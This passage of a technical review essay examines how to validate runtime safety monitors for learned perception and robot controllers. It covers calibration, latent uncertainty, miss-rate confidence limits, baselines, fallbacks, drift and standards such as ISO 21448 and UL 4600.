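The planner then searches for actions that stay safe for every prediction error within the calibrated regions. To cover a plan of T steps with total error probability δ, it calibrates each step at δ/T. With 20 steps and δ = 5 percent, each step is calibrated at 0.25 percent, which requires at least 399 calibration transitions.

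In simulation, the planner kept a robot arm below a height limit in 94 percent of runs and kept a rope away from an obstacle in all runs. Without the margins for prediction error, these figures were 31 and 69 percent. Without the restriction to familiar latents as well, they were 25 and 78 percent, so most of the benefit came from the error margins. The theorem assumes that errors during use are exchangeable with the calibration errors. Nath and colleagues support this assumption by calibrating on varied random runs, but the planner's own choices can still lead to different errors. The theorem also applies only to latents, so it can't cover a hazard that the encoder discards.

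*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) uses a latent representation whose coordinates have defined meanings, such as the smallest clearance in front of a car over the last few moments. Calibration bounds how far the encoder overestimates the coordinates. Safety rules combine these values by taking minima and maxima, which cannot amplify the errors, so one calibration covers every rule built from the same coordinates.

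A study using Waymo driving data compared two guarantees, each with a 90 percent target. One covers a randomly chosen moment in a drive, and the other covers all moments in the drive at once. For a rule about front clearance that was never broken, the monitor certified 96.9 percent of moments as safe under the first guarantee but only 64.1 percent under the second.

The weaker guarantee can hold even when the monitor misses many unsafe moments. Another rule was broken at about 4 percent of moments, and the monitor certified 31.9 percent of those as safe. The guarantee still held because it allows errors at 10 percent of all moments, which is more than the share that were unsafe. Under the stronger guarantee, the monitor certified no unsafe moments as safe, but it certified only 52 percent of all moments, down from 85 percent. To bound the share of unsafe moments that a monitor certifies,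 an engineer would have to calibrate on unsafe moments, as Mootz and colleagues do with hazards.

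## What validation a safety monitor would need

Conformal calibration can give a useless alarm a valid false alarm rate, so a calibrated threshold is weak evidence that a monitor works. The plan below tests each premise of the argument. The easier steps come first because they can rule out a monitor before anyone stages a hazard. Engineers should set the limits before they see the results.

| Step | Premise tested | Result that should stop deployment |
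|---|---|---|
| (a) Vary the input | The latent depends on the input | The width is constant, or a relevant hazard leaves the latent unchanged |
| (b) Add graded corruption and unseen kinds of novelty | Uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs | The score stays flat or falls on a kind of novelty that the monitor should detect |
| (c) Test on new hazards, including familiar ones | Unfamiliar inputs are the ones that matter for safety, and the miss rate is known | The upper confidence limit on the miss rate exceeds the target |
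| (d) Compare with simple baselines and an ensemble | High latent uncertainty indicates hazards | A simpler score catches as many hazards at the same false alarm rate |
| (e) Compare the monitor's misses with the model's errors | The score is high when the model is dangerously wrong | Undetected errors exceed the target |
| (f) Run the whole system with its fallback | None of the four: this tests whether alarms prevent harm | Accidents do not fall, or the system loses too much of its function |
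| (g) Repeat after every update and under drift | The error rates carry over to future inputs | Either error rate moves outside its limit |

### Does the latent respond to the input?

The diagnostics for posterior collapse take little time to run on a trained model. An engineer should also check that the posterior's width is repeatable, for instance by measuring it on ten nearly identical frames from each of 100 scenes. If the width varies as much within a scene as between scenes, the variation is noise, and no threshold on the width will be useful.

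A latent can pass these checks and still omit a hazard. Ma and colleagues propose testing whether a model responds to evidence that should change an action and ignores changes that shouldn't affect it. A simple way to test this is to compare paired scenes, such as the same street with and without a pedestrian. If adding the pedestrian doesn't change the latent, the monitor fails. The planner latent in Mootz and colleagues' maze failed in this way.

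### Graded corruption and unseen kinds of novelty

Corruption is convenient for testing because engineers can increase it step by step. Dario and colleagues did this to test monitors for a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor flags images with extreme brightness, saturation, entropy or edge content. Another records the range of the network's last-layer features for correct detections and flags anything outside that range. Neither uses latent uncertainty, but the results show what a test of any score should look for. The table gives percentages of images at light, medium and heavy corruption.

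| Corruption | Network makes an error | Flagged by image statistics | Flagged by network features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Brightness | 28, 45, 61 | 81, 98, 100 | 15, 22, 30 |
| Frosted blur | 27, 39, 41 | 20, 19, 72 | 14, 17, 19 |
| Gaussian noise | 32, 60, 82 | 100, 100, 100 | 15, 18, 13 |

The feature monitor responded correctly to brightness, but it flagged fewer images under heavy noise than under medium noise, even though the network got most of the heavy-noise images wrong. The image-statistics monitor barely responded to light and medium frosted blur, yet it flagged nearly every image with light noise, although the network got two thirds of those right. A test with one corruption at one severity would have missed most of this.

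Abnormal images can also produce either unusually high or unusually low uncertainty scores. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Deep Neural Network Latent Space Uncertainty*, Arnez, Radermacher and Terrier applied a form of MC dropout to the encoder of a network that labels every pixel of a driving image. They ran the encoder 32 times per image and measured the entropy of the resulting latents, which combines the spread of the latent with uncertainty about the encoder. Images from soiled cameras produced peaks at both very high and very low entropy, so an alarm on high entropy alone would miss the low-entropy images, on which the encoder was overconfident.

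Arnez and colleagues avoided this problem by training a classifier on the entropies of 140 clean and 140 soiled images. It reached an AUROC of 0.946, compared with 0.769 for the Mahalanobis distance. But the test images had the same kind of soiling as the training images, so the result does not show that latent entropy detects unseen kinds of novelty.

Ramakrishna and colleagues trained a β-VAE detector on simulated drives with limited rain and brightness. From its 30 latent dimensions, they chose the five whose KL divergence from the prior varied most as rain or brightness changed. The detector accumulated evidence from the average KL divergence over a window of 20 frames. It achieved an F1 score of 97 percent across scenes with ordinary conditions, scenes with heavy rain and high brightness, and scenes on an unfamiliar road.

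Ramakrishna and colleagues used rain and brightness to choose the latent dimensions, so success on the rainy, bright scene was likely. The unfamiliar road is better evidence of generality, but it is only one road. They also tuned the alarm settings on trial runs. They report a minimum sensitivity of 96 percent, but the paper's formula for recall (the share of novel inputs detected) is the usual formula for precision (the share of alarms that are right). If they applied it as written, the 96 percent figure sets no limit on the share of novel inputs that the detector misses.

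In their test on real photographs, the familiar scenes contained both traffic and pedestrians, while the novel scene had almost no pedestrians. The detector flagged 65 of the novel scene's 70 frames. A street with fewer pedestrians is usually safer, so in a safety monitor these correct novelty detections would be false alarms.

Other projects define novelty in terms closer to danger. *Embedded out-of-distribution detection on an autonomous robot platform* (2021) uses a β-VAE on a small robot and treats images of a clear lane as familiar, so a blocked lane counts as novel. *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* (2021) targets hazardous motion around a vehicle and reports detection 42 percent better than earlier methods. These choices make the third premise more plausible for the hazards the designers had in mind, but other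 hazards still need their own tests.

### Hazards that played no part in the design

Guérin and colleagues measured the share of a network's errors that a perfect novelty detector would catch. They tested two network architectures on three familiar image collections combined with 27 sets of novel images. The novel sets contained new classes, changed conditions such as blur, or adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes meant to cause errors. The median share was below 93 percent for new classes, on which every prediction is wrong by definition, and lower for the other two types.

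The share of errors a monitor catches depends heavily on how common novel inputs are in the test. Suppose a network is wrong on 6.3 percent of familiar images and on every novel one. A perfect novelty detector catches 94 percent of the errors if half of the images are novel, but only 14 percent if one image in 100 is. A validation report should therefore give separate miss rates for familiar and novel hazards, and weight them by how often each kind of hazard is likely to occur.

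The number of hazards in the test limits what it can establish. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of no misses in n independent hazards is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on the miss rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5 percent:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

A monitor must catch all of 299 test hazards to support a claim that its miss rate is below 1 percent, and all of 2,995 to support a claim that it is below 0.1 percent. If the monitor misses one hazard, the 1 percent claim requires 473 hazards. The test set of Arnez and colleagues contained 60 soiled images, so even a perfect score would have supported only a claim that the miss rate was below 4.9 percent.

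If one input in 10,000 is a hazard, an engineer would have to collect about 3 million inputs to encounter 299 hazards. Most projects will have to stage or simulate hazards, and then show that these resemble real ones.

The calculation assumes independent hazards, but a monitor that misses a pedestrian in one frame will usually miss the same pedestrian in the next. A common correction for N cases in groups of m is

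effective number = N / ( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )

where ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. The main test set of Dario and colleagues has 2,212 images of 79 runways, or about 28 images per runway. With ρ = 0.5, they are worth about 153 independent images, and with ρ = 1 they are worth 79. Suppose every image showed a hazard and a monitor missed none. The upper limit on the miss rate would be 0.14 percent if the images were independent, but 3.7 percent if each runway counted only once. Dario and colleagues recognised the similarity of such images when they trained their network, and kept all images of a runway on the same side of the split between training and validation data.

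*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of a robot controller, sets similar conditions for a deployment test: independent resets and random seeds, thresholds calibrated on separate clean data, and measurements of false alarms, misses and usable lead time.

Hazards also become less useful for testing when engineers reuse them. A monitor with a true miss rate of 1 percent has a 5 percent chance of passing the 299-hazard test. If a team tries 20 such monitors and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. The final test therefore needs hazards that the team did not use to choose the score, the latent dimensions or the threshold.

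### A guarantee from latent samples

Collecting hazards is expensive, so a guarantee that needs none would be valuable. Prashant and Easwaran, in *PAC-Based Formal Verification for Out-of-Distribution Data Detection*, try to provide one for VAE-based detectors. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and means that an error rate stays below ε with confidence 1 − δ. Their method has four steps:

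1. Train a VAE on familiar images and encode a calibration set of them.
2. Estimate the density of the calibration latents, and accept only regions where it exceeds a conformal threshold with significance level s.
3. Draw N points from the distribution that the VAE has learned over its latent space, and count the number r that fall outside the accepted regions.
4. Calculate the bound from r.

With L = ln(1/δ) and r′ = r(1 − s), the bound is

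ε = ( r′ + L + √(L² + 2r′L) ) / N

In one of their trials, 4,301 of 100,000 points fell outside the accepted regions. With δ set to one in a million, they report a bound of 4.57 percent.

Every sampled point comes from the distribution that the VAE learned from familiar images, so ε limits the false alarm rate, which is how often the detector rejects familiar latents. Prashant and Easwaran instead interpret ε as a limit on how often the detector mistakes a novel input for a familiar one. If the accepted region covered the whole latent space, the detector would accept every novel input. But no sampled point would fall outside the region, so r would be 0 and the formula would give a bound of 0.03 percent for the same N and δ.

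The method also assumes that the calibration data are exchangeable, that inputs during use come from the same distribution as the training data, and that the data contain regularities a model can learn. The second assumption excludes the novel inputs that the detector should find. In simulation, Prashant and Easwaran compared the bound with the share of sampled points outside the accepted regions, but not with the detector's misses on the rainy or dark images they had defined as novel. The bound can support a claim about false alarms if the learned latent distribution matches that of real familiar inputs, but measuring the miss rate still requires tests on novel inputs and hazards.

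### Baselines at the same false alarm rate

The simplest baseline is an alarm that flags inputs at random. If it flags 23 percent of them, it catches about 23 percent of errors.

Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor that used an image classifier's internal features to detect the classifier's errors on photographs with altered brightness. The published figures imply that it flagged 23 percent of the errors and 23 percent of the correct predictions, which is no better than flagging predictions at random. A monitor that used features from a separate autoencoder did slightly better, flagging 57 percent of the errors and 45 percent of the correct predictions.

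The same comparison changes the assessment of Dario and colleagues' runway monitors. They added a third monitor, which checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the intended range. The table gives results on the uncorrupted test images.

| Monitor | Share of errors flagged | Share of correct results flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 23% | 20% |
| Image statistics | 20% | 19% |
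| Network features | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but a random alarm with the same false alarm rate would have caught 39 percent. The network features did best relative to chance. Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is too great for safety-critical use.

To compare posterior width with an ensemble, an engineer should set both thresholds to give the same false alarm rate on the same ordinary data, then test both on the same hazards. The comparison should also include image statistics and the model's own confidence. An engineer who compares the scores on novelty instead of hazards may choose the wrong one. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors across 54 combinations of novel data and network, and found that the monitors ranked differently at detecting novelty than at detecting errors.

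Results from other tasks are an unreliable substitute for testing a monitor on its own task. *ReAP* (2026) compares failure monitors on three tasks with real robots. FIPER, which combines novelty in the embedding with uncertainty about actions, had a balanced accuracy of 0.800 for picking up cubes but 0.513 for folding cloth, barely better than guessing. SAFE-MLP, a small network that predicts failure from the controller's internal representation, scored 0.681 for picking up cubes and 0.688 for folding cloth.

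The comparison has to use a false alarm rate that the operator can handle. Suppose one input in 10,000 is a hazard, and a monitor misses 5 percent of hazards and raises false alarms on 5 percent of ordinary inputs. In a million inputs, it would catch 95 of the 100 hazards and raise 49,995 false alarms, so only about 0.2 percent of its alarms would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same miss rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to just under 0.01 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.01 percent would take 29,956 independent ordinary inputs without a false alarm.

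A score that outperforms others at a false alarm rate of 5 percent may do worse than them at 0.01 percent, where only the most extreme scores trigger an alarm. A high false alarm rate is acceptable only if the response causes little disruption, such as slowing down slightly or checking a second sensor.

### Shared failures

A monitor adds little protection if it fails on the same inputs as the model. Suppose a model makes a dangerous error on one input in 1,000. A monitor that misses 10 percent of these errors leaves one undetected error in 10,000 inputs. If the monitor misses 60 percent of them because it uses the same faulty features as the model, it leaves six. Engineers cannot use the monitor's overall miss rate on staged hazards to distinguish these cases, because the model may handle many of those hazards correctly. They therefore have to measure the monitor's miss rate on the model's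 errors, separately for each kind of hazard.

In the runway experiment, the network made errors on 82 percent of images under heavy noise, and the monitor that uses the network's features caught only 6 percent of these errors. Dario and colleagues explain that monitors tied to a model are more sensitive to whatever disturbs that model. This monitor examines the features of each runway the network detects, so it may have nothing to examine when the network misses a runway. The image statistics caught every error, but only by rejecting every image.

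*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends decorrelating monitoring from the techniques used in training, because monitors are mainly meant to catch failures that training did not remove. A posterior width from the monitored model's own encoder fits this advice poorly. A separate encoder would be better, and a separate sensor better still, though either could share errors with the model.

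The data used to fit a monitor also matters. Guérin and colleagues found that a network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. If an engineer uses those images to define what is normal, the monitor will treat the features of errors as normal. Leaving out misclassified images raised one monitor's average detection rate from 75 to 77 percent, and about 68 percent of its alarms were correct either way. The gain is small, but excluding the images takes almost no extra work.

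### Accidents and lost function with the fallback running

An alarm based on latent uncertainty makes people safer only if the response to it prevents harm. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes simulations that run the same scenarios with and without the monitor. Researchers can then count the accidents the monitor prevents and the unnecessary interventions it causes.

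Guerin and colleagues used this approach for a simulated car that must stop when a pedestrian steps out between parked cars. Their monitor checks the contrast of each image and whether detections are consistent between frames. It caught 76 percent of the frames with detection errors and wrongly flagged 9 percent of the others, but it prevented only half of the accidents and reduced the car's driving time by 80 percent of the full run. Any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, so one early false alarm could eliminate almost all of the driving time.

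Only about eight of the 53 runs involved an accident, so the estimate that the monitor prevents half of accidents is rough. If it prevented four of the eight, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 16 to 84 percent. The simulation also let the car stop instantly, which favours the monitor.

A false alarm can even make a system less safe. In another test by Guerin and colleagues, a drone had to choose an emergency landing zone while a monitor rejected zones that looked dangerous. The monitor caught 81 percent of the dangerous candidates, but when they scored the zone the drone finally used, it had removed only about a third of the hazard. Rejecting a good zone can leave the drone with no safe option, in which case it stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is.

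In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) examined the same problem for robot arms in simulation. They saved the state of the robot and its controller at many points in each attempt, then restarted from those points with different responses, running 128,340 continuations in total. In one test condition, 66 attempts failed. In 14 of them, simply continuing from at least one saved point met the criterion of a 50 percent chance of success. Allowing a scripted recovery as well raised this number to 34. In other conditions, the recovery script made success less likely. The value of an alarm therefore depends on which response the robot has available and when.

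They also calculated the highest false alarm rate at which stopping and restarting gives a lower loss than never intervening. Suppose 10 percent of attempts fail, and the loss is 1 unit for a restart, 0.1 for a successful attempt and 0.2 for a failed attempt that runs until the robot gives up. A detector that recognises every failure immediately saves 0.2 per failure, since the robot has to restart either way. A false alarm at the start of a good attempt adds the loss of a restart and may lead to further failures. With these numbers, the detector breaks even at a false alarm rate of 2 percent.

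In experiments, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found break-even rates between 2.0 and 3.3 percent for such a detector. Compared with never intervening, a real monitor tuned for 5 percent raised the cost of each completed task by about 8 percent of the cost of a restart. The real monitors passed standard measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but passed the cost calculation in none of 15.

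Those limits apply when a failure only wastes time. If each failure in the example also caused damage worth 5 units, and an immediate stop prevented it, the break-even rate would rise to 34 percent. Designers therefore have to state how much loss an accident, a stop and a delay would each cause before they can set an acceptable false alarm rate.

The test should also cover timing and computing power. The β-VAE detector of Ramakrishna and colleagues took 74 of the 77 milliseconds between camera images and needed about 12.6 frames, or about a second, to react. Their simulated car moved half a metre in that time, but a car at 50 kilometres per hour would travel about 13 metres. Their fallback was the simulator's own autopilot, which gets its information from the simulator, so the test provides little evidence of how well a fallback that relies on real sensors would work.

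In *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, Yuhas and Easwaran (2023) point out that the detector and the braking network share the same hardware, so giving the detector more time can make it more accurate but leaves less time for the network. They chose the settings of both together to minimise risk, which combines the likelihood of a failure with its severity. This lowered risk by 42.3 percent compared with their baseline while using equivalent computing resources.

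### Model updates and drift

A validation result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Guérin and colleagues note that two networks trained for the same task make different errors, so each has a different ideal monitor. Retraining can also change which latent dimensions collapse.

Small engineering changes count as updates too. *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* describes a detector that ran more than four times faster after conversion to 8-bit arithmetic. Its detection performance remained comparable, but the developers had to measure it to know that. After any such change, engineers should at least repeat the checks on the latent, recalibrate the threshold and rerun the hazard tests. They also need to include some new hazards each time, because a fixed set gradually starts to influence design choices.

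Drift in the false alarm rate is fairly easy to notice. With 10,000 independent ordinary inputs a day and a rate of 1 percent, the operator should see about 100 false alarms a day, and between 80 and 120 on most days. A day with 200 would be strong evidence of a change. A sudden fall is also worth investigating, because the score may have stopped responding.

Drift in the miss rate is much harder to detect, because a missed hazard raises no alarm. With the earlier figures of one hazard in 10,000 inputs and miss and false alarm rates of 5 percent, reviewers would have to examine about 190,000 unflagged inputs to find one missed hazard. Operators therefore need other evidence, such as accident and near-miss reports, a second sensor, or regular tests with staged hazards. If conditions change faster than operators can repeat these tests, they no longer know the miss rate and should return the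 system to the conditions in which they validated it.

### Regulators and standards

According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes runtime monitoring of a model's input, its output and its representation of the situation. Input monitoring checks that the input is within the operational design domain, the conditions for which engineers designed the system. Output monitoring includes uncertainty estimates, integrity checks and ensemble-based novelty detection.

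The paper argues that monitors for the internal representation are still missing, and proposes one that checks whether the features a landing network relies on are present. If they are absent, the system should discard the prediction, even when the image looks valid and the output is confident. Posterior width would not provide this check, because a narrow posterior does not show that the latent contains the right features.

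For road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers hazards from the limits of a function even when no part has failed, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI components. UL 4600 calls for developers of autonomous products to produce a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. The EU AI Act requires developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they define in advance, although cars and aircraft fall mainly under sector-specific rules.

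A system assessed in these ways could include a learned uncertainty score. The evidence for the system's safety would be measured error rates for a stated set of hazards, with confidence limits, and results from the complete system, including its fallback, rather than a high or low score.
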